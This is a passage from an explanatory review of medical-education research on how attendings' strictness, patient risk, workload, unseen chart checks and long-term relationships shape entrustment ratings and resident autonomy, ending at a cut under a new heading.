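Suppose the resident accounts for only 10% of the variance in ratings and a different attending rates her each time. The reliability of one rating is 0.10. After 10 ratings it is 10 ÷ (10 + 9), or 0.53, and after 50 it is 0.85, which is above the usual target of 0.8. A program can therefore learn a good deal from many ratings even if each is almost useless alone. But if one attending gives all 50, his strictness affects every rating and doesn't average out.

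### Ratings of surgical residents in Taiwan

In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 45,526 ratings from ear, nose and throat surgery programs across Taiwan. Over almost four years, 448 attendings rated 466 residents on a five-level scale.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Resident (some get higher ratings from everyone) | 26.9% |
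| Attending (some rate everyone higher) | 10.8% |
| Particular pairing of resident and attending | 10.4% |
| Type of task | 4.2% |
| Particular pairing of attending and task | 3.1% |
| Workplace, such as ward or operating room | 2.5% |
| Particular pairing of resident and task | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 40.1% |

The three rows that involve the attending add up to 24.3%, nearly as much as the resident's share. The variances that Chen and colleagues report imply that an attending stricter than about five in six colleagues would rate residents roughly a third of a level below average. Ratings drop by about the same amount (0.34 of a level) when a case is advanced rather than routine. The residents' and attendings' hospitals together explained only about 2% of the variance, so strict attendings were not simply concentrated in strict hospitals.

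The share for particular pairings reflects that some attendings rate a certain resident higher or lower than you would expect from their strictness and her usual performance. Those who rate her higher may get on well with her or have seen her mostly on good days. No two attendings rated the same encounter, so the data can't show which of them judged her correctly.

The resident's share is hard to interpret too. The residents ranged from PGY3 to PGY7, and for most tasks the national guidelines set the expected level at 2 for a PGY3 and 5 for a PGY7. Some of the 26.9% therefore reflects seniority, which an attending can look up. The model also had no term for time, so a resident's improvement over the years was probably counted under "everything else".

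Chen and colleagues estimate that ten ratings from three attendings, covering three types of task and two workplaces, have a reliability of 0.65. Thirty ratings from six attendings, covering a wider range of tasks and workplaces, reach 0.80. By the same method, 100 ratings from one attending, covering three types of task and two workplaces, would reach only about 0.51. A program judging whether a resident is ready would therefore do better to get ratings from two more attendings than to collect 90 more from the same one.

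These figures apply when a program wants to know a resident's actual level. For ranking residents against one another, ten ratings are enough to reach 0.77, because an attending who is equally strict with everyone doesn't change the order. This holds only if the same attendings rate all the residents. The decision to let a resident work alone still depends on her actual level, since the best resident in a weak group may still be unsafe.

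### Asking how much supervision a trainee needs

On many older forms, attendings rated a performance with labels such as "satisfactory". Two anesthetists could watch a resident insert a breathing tube, agree on everything she did, and still choose different labels. *Entrustability Scales* (2016) recommends rating how ready a trainee is for independent practice, on a scale based on the decisions attendings make every day. According to the article, this increases reliability. *Faculty and Resident Perspectives on Using Entrustment Anchors for Workplace-Based Assessment* (2019) also cites research supporting such scales, but notes a lack of evidence on how and why they work.

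Ratings on a supervision scale may still depend little on which resident is being rated. *Validity of entrustment scales within anesthesiology residency training* reports a reliability of 0.73 from 2,309 ratings of 35 residents, or about 66 ratings each. If that figure is the reliability of a resident's average over all her ratings, the formula above implies that differences between residents account for only about 4% of the variance in single ratings. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* tested a scale for pathologists and found that residents accounted for 5%.

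These shares could be low even if the attendings judged well, because they also depend on how much the residents differ. The pathology residents averaged 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for differences between them, and the anesthesiology residents were all near the start of their training. The residents in Taiwan were spread over several years of training, which probably helps explain their larger share. The same attendings using the same form would look more reliable in a program whose residents differ more.

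The question itself is also a problem, because an attending who would stay in the room with any resident can truthfully report that he needed to be there. A clearer scale may remove disagreements about what "satisfactory" means, but it won't remove real differences in how cautious attendings are.

A trainee and a supervisor who were both present can also disagree about how much supervision was needed. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, trainees and their supervisors separately rated the same work on a nine-point scale. They gave the same rating 32% of the time and were within one point 66% of the time. Supervisors' ratings averaged 6.8 and trainees' self-ratings averaged 6.1, so supervisors were more trusting on average.

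Even when raters agree, their ratings may not carry over to other settings. *The Reliability of Rater Variability* (2020) discusses a study in which raters agreed well about residents in simulations and fairly well about residents in clinical practice. But the two sets of ratings were unrelated, so a resident's performance in the simulation did not predict how much supervisors would trust them on the job.

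### Adjusting for strict attendings

Chen and colleagues point out that Matthew Kelleher's group had earlier found raters to be a major source of variation in internal medicine. *Developing the Expected Entrustment Score* (Schauer, Kinnear and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kelleher's program at the University of Cincinnati tries to correct for this. The program predicts each rating from the rater, the rotation and the time of year, then compares the prediction with the rating the resident actually received. If a strict attending usually gives 2.6 on a certain ward in October, a resident who gets a 3 from him has done better than expected.

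In *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency*, Kelleher, Kinnear and colleagues (2021) used these adjusted scores to identify 26 residents with unusually low ratings over three years. They compared written comments from these residents' first six months with comments about 13 other residents. The researchers who first coded the comments didn't know which group a resident belonged to. Comments about the low-rated residents more often described missed details, poor communication with patients and trouble seeing the overall picture. One rater advised supervisors to "keep close eye on them, look at everything".

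This suggests that low adjusted ratings reflect more than raters' strictness. But the comments don't independently confirm the ratings, because the people who wrote them also gave some of the ratings. A rater with a poor opinion of a resident could easily give both a low rating and a critical comment.

The Cincinnati residents received about 1,246 ratings each, so chance differences between ratings should mostly average out. Few programs collect anywhere near that many. The adjustment corrects only for how strict a rater is on average, so an attending's dislike of a particular resident still lowers that resident's score.

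A more basic objection is that the strict attending may be right. Perhaps he watches residents more closely than his colleagues do and sees mistakes they miss, in which case the adjustment throws away useful information. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* treats raters as "meaningfully idiosyncratic" rather than as random noise. The study used the rater's role as a rough guide to direct contact with the trainee, and for some of the ratings, role explained part of the differences between raters. Before correcting for an unusual rater, a program should find out how much of the resident's work he saw.

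### Lenient raters and supervisors who step back

A record that contains only ratings of readiness can make a lenient rater look more trusting than a supervisor who gives residents more freedom. One attending may rate a resident as ready to work alone but still stand beside her the next morning, while another gives her a lower rating but stays in his office all afternoon while she works.

In surgery, a smartphone app called SIMPL collects separate ratings of how well a resident performed and how much autonomy she had. After an operation, the attending and the resident each enter their ratings without seeing the other's answers. The autonomy scale has four levels: "show and tell", "active help", "passive help" and "supervision only".

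With enough operations per surgeon, a researcher could compare surgeons who work with similar residents on similar cases. The surgeons in this table are invented.

| Surgeon | Performance ratings, compared with colleagues | Autonomy, as residents report it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Higher | About the same | Rates leniently |
| B | About the same | Higher | Steps back more |
| C | Higher | Higher | Thinks more highly of residents and acts on it, or does both A and B |

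Residents' reports help because a lenient surgeon might also exaggerate how much freedom he gave. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of a workplace-based assessment for the United States general surgical trainees’*, analyzed data from 4,616 residents and 2,763 surgeons. After correction for measurement error, surgeons' and residents' ratings correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 for autonomy, depending on the year of training, but only at 0.45 to 0.63 for performance. They probably agreed more about autonomy because both could see who was holding the instruments.

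Sun and colleagues found that 10 to 17 different procedures per resident were enough for a reliability of 0.8. But they did not count differences between surgeons as a source of error, so their results don't show how many surgeons a program needs to ask. They cite an earlier SIMPL study that examined variation between raters and found that 60 ratings of autonomy and 40 of performance were needed. Autonomy may take more ratings because it depends more on who is supervising, though differences between operations could also explain the gap.

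### Why some supervisors give more freedom

Santen, Wolff and colleagues held separate focus groups with attendings and residents for *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*. They gave the residents the names of three attendings and asked how each managed residents' autonomy. Residents are well placed to answer this because they see how different attendings treat the same person.

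Santen and colleagues report accounts of attendings who micromanaged and others who barely dealt with the residents' patients. In these accounts, some attendings would let a junior resident look after a very sick patient, while others wouldn't trust a fourth-year resident with a less sick one. The researchers conclude that the resident, the patient and the department all affect autonomy by influencing the attending, who may still give more or less of it whatever the case.

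Attendings who gave residents similar amounts of freedom could have very different reasons. One gave residents as much freedom as possible because he or she thought independent experience was valuable and current rules had harmed their training. A resident said another attending "doesn't want to know information" and preferred not to see the patient at all. The first attending will probably want to hear from a resident who gets into trouble, but the resident may hesitate to call the second. A record of how often attendings enter the room would put both in the same category.

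Attendings can also be cautious for several reasons. One attending was comfortable letting residents try again when he or she could rescue them from almost any mistake. By that reasoning, a skilled attending can give more freedom because the patient is safer if the resident fails. A resident thought another attending lacked confidence and therefore ordered every test and many consultations. If so, that attending's close supervision would be weak evidence about the resident.

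The four groups all came from one program, and people in a group may enjoy talking about their most extreme colleagues. Attendings were also always present in these emergency departments, so giving trainees freedom meant staying out of their way.

The 20 supervisors in *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* had between 2 and 13 years of clinical experience, but all had supervised for less than five years. They generally started new trainees with "more supervision/less trust", whatever the trainees' academic credentials. One supervised even senior trainees closely until seeing enough progress.

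Supervisors with more clinical experience were more willing to trust trainees and saw themselves more as guides than as gatekeepers. They also talked more about adapting to what a trainee expected. Less experienced supervisors relied on checklists and clear limits on what a trainee could do. This fits the idea that confident doctors can give up control more easily, but the study had no long-standing supervisors for comparison, and the interviewer worked at the same institution as the people she interviewed.

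Experience can also have the opposite effect. A resident in the emergency medicine study mentioned an attending who had been "burnt so many times" that he now overdid everything and admitted it. Two attendings with 20 years of experience could therefore supervise very differently, depending on what had gone wrong for them.

Some of what looks like a supervisor's style comes from the workplace. The family medicine trainees had restricted access to electronic records, which limited their ability to prescribe or refer patients, and their supervisors were legally responsible for what they did. A supervisor there could trust a trainee completely and still have to be involved. Other supervisors gave what they called "fake trust", leaving trainees to work alone despite doubts about them because there were too many patients. These supervisors would appear to be the most trusting in the clinic if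 records showed only how much autonomy they granted.

### Measuring propensity to trust

An article from the Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM) suggests that an attending's propensity to trust may influence ratings without the attending noticing. Researchers could test this by using a questionnaire to measure how readily attendings trust people, then comparing how much autonomy each gives the same residents. Published studies that do this are hard to find, and Santen and colleagues list the question as one for future work.

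Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that such a questionnaire might not predict much. In the studies that Colquitt and colleagues pooled, propensity to trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in risk-taking. Yet the emergency physicians and their residents described large, predictable differences between attendings.

Both could be true if those differences have little to do with how much supervisors trust people in general. An attending may think well of almost everyone and still stay in the room because he fears a lawsuit or doubts that he could repair a mistake. It would therefore be useful to ask attendings about their tolerance of risk and confidence in their own clinical skill, as well as about trust.

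It would also need to measure attendings more than once. One emergency physician said that "my last miss" probably played a huge role in how far they let a resident work something out. If a missed diagnosis can make attendings much more cautious for the next few weeks, a single questionnaire in September won't predict how closely they supervise in March.

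## Field studies of patient risk, workload and unseen checks

An attending whose caution never changed would still give the same resident more freedom on some days than on others. A resident who ran the ward alone on Tuesday may have the attending beside her on Wednesday because a patient is dying, then be alone again on Thursday because the attending has a clinic across town.

Researchers have studied these decisions in practice by watching teams at work or talking to attendings while they still remembered particular patients. In *Entrustment Decision Making in the Intensive Care Unit*, Conroy, McCallister and Gustin (2024) interviewed ten intensive care attendings at one Ohio hospital during their weeks on the unit or within three days of finishing. They asked each to describe recent decisions about how much to let a trainee do.

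### Sick patients and hard tasks

One of these attendings listed patients for whom they would almost automatically come into the hospital at night. The list included young people, pregnant women, people with asthma, anyone on a ventilator with very low oxygen, and anyone about to go on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart. The list did not include any criteria about the resident on duty. Another attending took over from a trainee when a patient got worse and a lot was happening at once, and said this "was not because of an entrustment issue". In the trust models, this is perceived risk.

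In another article called *Bridging the gap*, Kwan, Crampton and colleagues (2016) reported similar views from 12 emergency physicians at a large Sydney hospital. They asked these supervisors how they would oversee a PGY1 who was seeing an adult with chest pain or an elderly patient who had fallen. The supervisors wanted to know the PGY1's work before they stepped back. But they would supervise closely or take over if the patient was unstable or critically ill, however well they knew the doctor. One said that warning signs in the first assessment made you think "I can't let that one go".

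A single patient can also involve both easy and hard tasks. The Sydney supervisors thought most PGY1s could examine a patient but would struggle to turn the findings into a diagnosis. A supervisor might therefore let a PGY1 see a woman who had fallen, after telling him to find out why she fell and whether she takes blood thinners. An observer at the bedside would see the PGY1 working alone and wouldn't know that the supervisor had already done some of the diagnostic reasoning.

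The harm a mistake does depends partly on how quickly someone can correct it. One intensive care attending stands nearby in gloves and gown when someone new does a procedure, and steps back as he or she gets more comfortable with that person. An attending who is already gloved can take over within seconds. An attending could therefore reasonably let a resident do a risky procedure at two in the afternoon, when he is in the next room, but tell her to wait for him at two in the morning, when he is at home.

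Someone other than the attending can step in if a resident needs help. Conroy and colleagues heard from attendings who gave residents more freedom because they trusted the fellow, a more senior doctor training in intensive care, to decide what the residents could do. Others counted on neighboring teams for backup. A resident may lose some freedom when the fellow is away, even though her own work hasn't changed, because that freedom partly reflected the attending's trust in the fellow.

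### When nobody is free

The Sydney supervisors expected very little of new PGY1s. But they said that when the department was especially busy, PGY1s sometimes had to work with little supervision because the supervisors were needed elsewhere. One thought it would be foolish to ignore patient flow and time pressure, because they affect how you supervise.

Kwan and colleagues describe this as an increase in entrustment and call it counterintuitive. It is less puzzling if autonomy increased without an increase in trust. The supervisors had less time for the PGY1s on busy days but don't seem to have thought better of them, much like the family medicine supervisors in Saudi Arabia who spoke of "fake trust".

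When a supervisor sends a PGY1 to see a sprained ankle, a mistake probably won't harm the patient much, and the supervisor can come if called. In a crowded department, the PGY1 may get whoever is next in the queue, and a supervisor who is resuscitating someone else can't come quickly. The PGY1 looks equally independent in both cases, but in the crowded department supervision decreases just when help is harder to get.

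Kwan and colleagues expect that beyond some point supervisors would insist on direct supervision however busy they were, but the interviews don't show where that point is. The interviews were part of a project to write two EPAs, so nobody counted how often PGY1s worked alone or recorded what happened to their patients.

Attendings in Ohio described some autonomy as incidental, in that a trainee worked unsupervised because the attending was holding a clinic at another site or taking night call from home. The attendings hadn't necessarily decided to trust the trainee, but how the work went affected how much they trusted the trainee afterwards. Kwan and colleagues likewise suggest that giving PGY1s more autonomy early on might help supervisors judge sooner whether to trust them.

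A busy night is a poor test of a resident, though. The attending sees few of the resident's decisions, and a resident with 12 patients may make mistakes she wouldn't make with six.

### Four kinds of oversight

Supervisors can do much to oversee trainees without standing at the bedside. During their 216 hours with Canadian teaching teams, Kennedy and colleagues recorded what supervisors did to ensure good patient care, and in 2007 they sorted these activities into types. The doctors and nurses had agreed to be observed but didn't know the researchers were interested in supervision, so they had less reason to supervise more carefully than usual.

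Routine oversight consists of checks the supervisor plans in advance, such as daily rounds. One resident said you always know you will go through the patients with the attending within a few hours, "so it is always safe". Where hospital policy requires it, supervisors routinely repeat every history and examination that a medical student does.

In responsive oversight, something prompts the supervisor to look more closely. In one case, a team wanted to send home a man with severe lung disease because he was up and about and going outside to smoke, but his blood gases, which show how well the lungs are working, were terrible. The attending couldn't make sense of this and so examined the man very carefully, watched him and talked to him. The attending didn't need a low opinion of the team to notice the mismatch. Doubts about a trainee can also prompt closer oversight. Another supervisor had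 little confidence in one trainee's physical examinations and constantly double-checked them.

In direct patient care, the supervisor stops supervising and treats the patient. In one case, a team was examining a junior resident's patient, a woman with lung cancer and an irregular heartbeat, when her heart rate rose dramatically. The attending and the senior resident quickly discussed whether a drug to slow it might lower her blood pressure too far. The attending then fetched the drug and injected it. Nobody discussed the plan with the junior resident at the time.

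In backstage oversight, supervisors check a trainee's work without the trainee being directly aware of it. Supervisors looked up test results on the computer, or examined patients after the resident had gone home from a night on call. One attending always double-checked all the blood work to make sure nobody had missed anything. The attending said this wasn't a matter of distrust, and added, "I am a little more careful than they think."

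Routine oversight, responsive oversight and direct care differ in how much the supervisor does, while backstage oversight is defined by the trainee being unaware of it. A check can therefore be both routine and backstage, as when an attending reads every blood result each evening without the trainee knowing. A researcher who asked only residents how closely their attendings supervise them would miss these checks.

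### Autonomy with a hidden safety net

Electronic records let attendings check on residents from home. In *Attending Physician Remote Access of the Electronic Health Record*, Martin, Tulla and colleagues (2017) surveyed and interviewed general medicine attendings at the University of Chicago within two weeks of a rotation. They collected 59 responses from 45 attendings, some of whom took part after more than one rotation.

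| What attendings reported after a rotation | Responses (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Used the record to confirm what residents had told them | 55 |
| Found information that residents had not adequately passed on | 54 |
| Found such information often | 15 |
| Changed a patient's care the next day on rounds | 51 |
| Changed it at once by calling the covering team from home | 32 |

These numbers don't show how often residents left things out. A resident who reported 200 results well and forgot one would still put her attending among the 54. Some omissions may have been reasonable, such as when a result came back after the resident last spoke to the attending. Fuglestad and Schenarts (2017) write in *Supervision Is Not Education*, a commentary on the survey, that 93% of attendings discovered incorrect information from residents. The survey reported missing information, which is milder because a resident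 can leave something out without saying anything incorrect.

A resident whose attending is reading the chart at home probably still has autonomy for the purpose of learning, up to a point. If she chooses a treatment at eight in the evening and thinks nobody will look at it before morning, she has to make up her own mind. If the attending reads the order, agrees and says nothing, the decision was hers. But if he corrects it without telling her, she may conclude that her plan worked. She then has the experience of deciding alone without finding out whether she decided well.

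It is less clear that the attending trusts the trainee. If he reads every blood result himself, he doesn't depend on her to report them. He still depends on her for anything the record can't confirm, such as whether she felt the abdomen she describes as soft. His unseen checks may also help him decide how far to rely on her for such things, because they let him see, at little risk to the patient, how she works when she thinks she is alone.

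One Chicago attending, who called this "trust but verify", checked some things at random and said, "I'm not going to say anything if things are fine." Random checks give a fairer picture of a resident than checks made only when the attending is worried, but it takes many to catch an occasional lapse. If a resident fails to pass on one important result in 20, an attending who checks ten at random has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 60 checks, that chance falls to about 5%.

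Fuglestad and Schenarts worry that residents' training may also suffer when attendings check the record without talking to them. They argue that attendings once had to get information from residents, who had to decide what was most important and connect the raw data with the attending's decision. An attending who gets everything from the record can skip that conversation. They would like residents to write down their reasoning and attendings to read it and discuss the mistakes. By the figures they cite, fewer than 30% of residents get feedback on their notes. Their worry is plausible, but they don't compare residents trained before and after electronic records.

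There is little direct evidence on what happens when a resident notices the checking. Martin and colleagues didn't ask residents about this, or measure how often attendings explained the changes they made. Residents probably notice some of it, because an order the attending changed by phone overnight is in the chart the next morning. The pediatric residents Gin and colleagues interviewed felt undermined by excessive supervision, but they were talking about supervision in general. A resident might react differently to learning that her attending had caught a dangerous result she had missed.

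Noticing the checks could also change how a resident works. If she knows that the attending reads all the results, she may stop mentioning them, and he may then think she missed them. Or she may read them less carefully because he will read them too. In both cases, he can no longer assume that he is seeing how she works unsupervised. He could avoid some of this by telling residents on the first day that he looks at the record in the evenings and will explain anything he changes. Random checks would still work if residents couldn't predict which patients he would look at.

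Patients don't know about these checks either. *The do's, don't and don't knows of supporting transition*, a set of guidelines on training, points out that Kennedy and colleagues included no patients in their study, so their model relies on professionals' assumptions about what patients think. A patient who believes the resident is in sole charge might be relieved to learn about the checks.

Some programs could soon do this kind of checking on a larger scale. *Supervising Trainee Inter-Visit Care Using EHR Learning Analytics* is about the messages and test results that residents receive between patients' visits. In 2021, 20% of internal medicine program directors knew of harm or near misses after residents had made unsupervised decisions about these messages and results, and very few programs monitored this work in a structured way. One proposal is to measure how long each resident spends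 on the messages to help find those who are struggling. This is much cruder than having an attending read a chart, because a resident who takes a long time may be struggling or just careful.

### Ten pairs on the ward

Attendings clearly respond to the patient and the workload. Gilchrist and colleagues' study of ten Canadian pairs offers some evidence on how much attendings also respond to their opinion of the resident. The researchers identified 37 incidents in which the attending noticeably supervised or might have been expected to, and sorted the attendings' behavior into eight types. The table covers four of these types.

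| What the attending did | When the resident had a weakness or needed help | When the attending had no such concern |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the bedside | The resident asked for help | The patient might have been dying |
| Took over a task | The resident couldn't manage a life-threatening condition | It made work on the ward more efficient |
| Helped with a decision | The resident lacked the confidence to decide | The resident kept excellent notes and knew the patient well |
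| Checked the work without directly observing it | The resident's earlier work was unimpressive | The resident's earlier work was impressive |

These actions do not reliably show what the attending thought of the resident. One attending went to a bedside because they were nearby and thought the patient might be about to die. Another did a task for a resident but called it "easily a task I could have completely delegated".

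Within each pair, the attending's opinion of the resident stayed fairly steady while the amount of help varied from one incident to the next, so the opinion can't explain the variation. Attendings gave more help when a resident asked for it or had little experience with a task, but they also often did so because of the patient or the situation on the ward. Gilchrist and colleagues conclude that factors other than the trainee matter at least as much, and that patient care may be the stronger influence on these wards.

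An attending's opinion of a resident may still matter. The residents were volunteers in their second and third years, and the researchers think most were at least competent. If the attendings thought well of nearly all of them, their opinions had little chance to affect supervision. An attending who thought a resident was dangerous might have supervised very differently.

The study also paired each attending with only one resident, so it can't show whether an attending would have watched a weaker resident more closely. The researchers followed the resident rather than the attending, so they may have missed some backstage checks, although they asked about these in the interviews. The link between an attending's opinion of a resident and the supervision he or she gave could therefore be somewhat stronger than it looked.

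These results raise a problem for the scale that Canadian programs recommend, on which attendings report how much they had to do, up to "I did not need to be there". An attending who stays away and checks the work later because the resident has impressed him could choose that answer, but so could one who does the same despite doubts about her resident. Gilchrist and colleagues recommend recording the reason as well. A program could then distinguish a resident left alone because she "handled the last three admissions well" from one left alone because the attending "had a clinic".

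### Reading trust from supervision

An attending's behavior is better evidence of his trust when he could easily have acted differently. If he leaves a resident alone with a sick patient while he is free to help, he has chosen to do so, whereas a busy attending may have had no choice.

| Situation | Attending leaves the resident alone | Attending stays or comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patient, attending free | Strong sign of trust | Weak sign of doubt, since he might do this with anyone |
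| Routine patient, attending free | Weak sign of trust | Stronger sign of doubt, unless he came to teach |
| Routine patient, attending busy | Very weak sign of trust | Strong sign of doubt |

Suppose an attending trusts half of his residents. On quiet nights with a sick patient, he leaves 60% of the residents he trusts alone and 10% of the others. If you see a resident alone on such a night, there is an 86% chance that he trusts her. On busy nights he leaves 90% of the trusted residents alone and 80% of the others, so the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% for any resident. These percentages are invented, but in any hospital where attendings have to leave nearly everyone alone on busy nights, seeing a resident alone on such a night is much weaker evidence of trust.

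An attending who seems to have left a resident alone may still be relying on the fellow or reading the chart from home. Some of the Ohio attendings gave every trainee freedom at first and adjusted it later, so a resident working alone on her first day with one of them hasn't yet earned any particular trust. Attendings and trainees there also discussed beforehand how a task would go and how much supervision the trainee would have. Trainees sometimes started these discussions, so a resident may have an attending beside her because she asked for one.

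A better study would follow the same attending with several residents and compare shifts with similar patients and staffing. Where the hospital logs who opens each chart, researchers could count remote checks without relying on anyone's memory. If the attending consistently supervises one resident less closely than another under the same conditions, his opinion of them is a likely reason. If he stays beside both, he may distrust both or may never leave any resident alone, and researchers would have to ask him which.

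## Long-term studies of the supervisor-trainee relationship

A trainee in Dutch general practice spends the first year in one practice with one or two supervisors, while a hospital resident may get a new attending every few weeks. If time together helps supervisors judge trainees, those in general practice should know much better which trainees can work unsupervised.

A supervisor may need very little time to trust a trainee with a single skill. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, one supervisor did an ultrasound scan on one patient, watched a resident scan the second perfectly, and trusted her with the third. But good scans wouldn't show whether the resident takes advice or still works carefully when she is tired of the job.

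The supervisors in *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents* work with the same residents for one to three years, in clinics where each resident has about 150 half-day sessions. They said that working with a resident repeatedly let them see patterns in how she prepares, reasons and follows up, and whether she acts on feedback. A supervisor who meets a resident only once won't see whether advice changed anything.

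Repeated contact also helps supervisors and trainees agree on what they expect. "Call me if you're worried" may mean a high fever to the supervisor and a collapse to the trainee, and they may discover the difference only after a few cases. Over a year the trainee will make some mistakes, so the supervisor can see whether she reports them and what she does next.

### The first weeks in general practice

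In *How Entrustment Is Informed by Holistic Judgments Across Time* (2017), Sagasser, Fluit and colleagues studied seven pairs of supervisors and first-year residents in Dutch family medicine. Over two days, a researcher observed consultations, debriefings and teaching meetings, then interviewed supervisors and residents separately.

Supervisors' trust in a resident developed in three phases. They first relied on what they knew about the resident before the training began. In the next two weeks, they considered the resident's knowledge and skill, how the resident reasoned, made decisions and dealt with patients, and their own intuition. Once the resident worked independently, supervisors kept reconsidering their trust based on the resident's overall growth rather than a fixed list of tasks.

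Judging residents this way is practical because family medicine residents see many kinds of complaints, mostly alone, and a supervisor can't approve each kind separately. A resident who reasons well about a rash and a sore back will probably reason well about a sore knee. She may do less well with chest pain, though, and a supervisor with a good general impression of her could overlook that. Two days of observation can't show how a relationship develops, so the account of the earlier phases probably depends partly on what people remembered.

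de Jonge, Govaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisors’ approaches to the early entrustment of clinical tasks*, observed the beginning directly. They spent 56 hours with four pairs in the Maastricht program, visiting in the first or second week and again between the third and fifth. The supervisors had interviewed and ranked prospective trainees but had not seen their grades.

Within a few days, all four trainees were treating minor complaints on their own. The supervisors cared less about how well a trainee did a particular task than about whether she knew her limits and would ask for help in time. One supervisor had a higher opinion of his trainee because she got stuck while taking a patient's history and came to ask for help.

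The supervisors differed in how quickly they stepped back. One, who said he trusts easily, checked his trainee at first, found that she kept to their agreements, and soon supervised from the background. Another discussed and approved everything his trainee would do alone, and said he tends to want control. But he also said he was "not at all compulsive" about supervising, because his earlier trainees had all done well. Perhaps he meant that he needed to hear about every patient but not to see them. The study ended after five weeks, so it can't show whether the two men supervised more alike by spring.

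Under Australian rules, less of this depends on the supervisor's temperament. *Initial supervision*, guidance from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), requires an assessment in the first four weeks of a trainee's first practice placement. The supervisor also reviews all consultation records until confident that this is no longer necessary, so a trusting supervisor can still stop sooner than a cautious one.

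### What happens over a year

*Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship* reports on six focus groups in Amsterdam with 15 general practice supervisors and 34 trainees. Both sides said trust starts with a "click", and one supervisor called the first impression "virtually immutable".

If that were literally true, the rest of the year would make no difference to trust. But supervisors in the same study also based their trust on how trainees used feedback, which takes time to see. Perhaps later evidence changes supervisors' minds, but only a little. They may also remember their correct first impressions better than their wrong ones. Physicians in the video experiments revised their opinions within minutes, but they had no relationship with the trainee to protect.

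Trainees trusted a supervisor more when the supervisor was available, willing to help and interested in them personally. One trainee who had no "click" with a supervisor found it harder to show vulnerability. A supervisor whom a trainee doesn't trust could therefore learn less about her difficulties in a year than someone she trusted would learn in a month.

The trainees felt less connected to their supervisors during the second year of the program, when they did rotations of three to six months elsewhere, in hospital or emergency medicine, care for the elderly and psychiatry. The type of workplace may have mattered as much as the length of the rotations. The study included no supervisors from these short rotations.

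### The argument for longer placements

The Saudi family medicine trainees moved on every three months, so each supervisor treated them as new and took time to build trust again. Hirsh, Holmboe and ten Cate (2014) argue in *Time to Trust* that short rotations undermine supervisors' ability to make serious entrustment decisions. In their view, a supervisor who barely knows a trainee may not trust her to work alone even if others report that she is competent.

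They suggest that some programs practice "defensive training", by analogy with doctors who order doubtful tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Such programs supervise heavily to avoid mistakes, and trainees never learn to take full responsibility.

Hirsh and his co-authors favor longitudinal integrated clerkships, in which medical students follow patients and work with the same teachers for many months instead of finishing one specialty before starting the next. They also cite a study of three internal medicine programs in which everyone except the faculty recognized that patient care often suffered when residents changed rotations. If faculty are the least aware of this problem, they may also underestimate the benefit of longer placements.

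*Time to Trust* is a commentary, and Hirsh directed a clerkship of this kind at Harvard. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that supervisors who know trainees longer judge them more accurately.

Longer placements also have a drawback, because a trainee who spends a year with one supervisor is judged mostly by that supervisor's standards. The Taiwanese surgical ratings suggest that a program learns more from ratings by a few more attendings than from many more ratings by the same one. A program could keep the long-term supervisor and have other doctors observe the trainee occasionally.

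### Too little and too much trust

In interviews with Gin and colleagues, pediatric residents who had worked mostly under third-year residents described what it was like when a supervisor trusted them too much or too little.

| What residents described | Too little trust | About the right amount | Too much trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Few chances to decide, and correction without guidance | Help that matched what they needed to learn | Taught themselves, or asked nurses, attendings or other residents |
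| Confidence | Felt belittled and undermined | Felt valued and surer of their judgment | Rose if the task went well, but otherwise gave way to doubt and fear |
| Patient care | Had little say in decisions | Felt responsible for the patient | Felt lost and worried about safety, though sometimes willing to take it on |

Too much trust had the most mixed effects. One resident said it pushes you to make a decision and act on it, but that you feel "like you're learning in the dark". Too much trust can also mislead the supervisor. If a nurse quietly tells the resident what to do and the patient recovers, the supervisor may give the resident the credit and leave her alone with a harder case next time.

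Some of these residents may have misread their supervisors. They inferred trust from how much support they got, and often felt overtrusted when the supervisor was busy, but a busy supervisor may still have had doubts about them. Residents also described feeling undertrusted early in a rotation, when supervisors tended to supervise more directly anyway. Frequent rotations could therefore make a good resident feel distrusted repeatedly, even though each new supervisor is only being careful with someone they don't know yet.

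The interviews by Gin and colleagues show how residents thought trust had affected them. Those perceptions matter if they change whether residents ask for help. The study didn't measure what the residents learned or what happened to their patients, so it can't show how much supervision would have been best.

### After a mistake

None of these studies followed a supervisor and trainee through a concealed mistake and its aftermath, but they do suggest why an ordinary mistake need not do lasting damage. One Maastricht supervisor told his trainee, who felt as if she were walking a tightrope, that mistakes are part of learning. Another wanted his trainee to know that he would notice if she missed something and that they would discuss it.

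A concealed mistake is more damaging than a disclosed one because it casts doubt on everything the trainee has said before. If a supervisor discovers in May that a trainee hid a wrong dose, he can no longer assume that the lack of bad news since September was a sign of good work, since she may have been hiding other mistakes. The Maastricht supervisor who trusts easily added that he does so if his confidence "is not betrayed".

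Trust is also harder to regain after a trainee hides a mistake than after she performs a procedure clumsily. A supervisor can watch her next five procedures to see whether her skill has improved. But he learns little about her honesty from a run of reports without problems, because she would give the same reports if she were still hiding mistakes. He learns more about it when she reports a mistake.

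For example, say the supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the trainee has stopped hiding mistakes, and that if she hasn't, she will still report half of them. Each month she makes one mistake that he would find out about anyway, and she reports it. His estimate of the chance that she has stopped rises to 67% after the first month, 80% after the second, 89% after the third and 94% after the fourth.

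With these invented numbers, a three-month rotation would end before the supervisor was 90% sure, while a year in one practice would leave plenty of time. In reality, he would probably need longer. The trainee knows that he is checking, so she might report her mistakes only because she expects him to find them. If he reacts angrily to the first one, she also has a new reason to hide the next.

### Better evidence or affection

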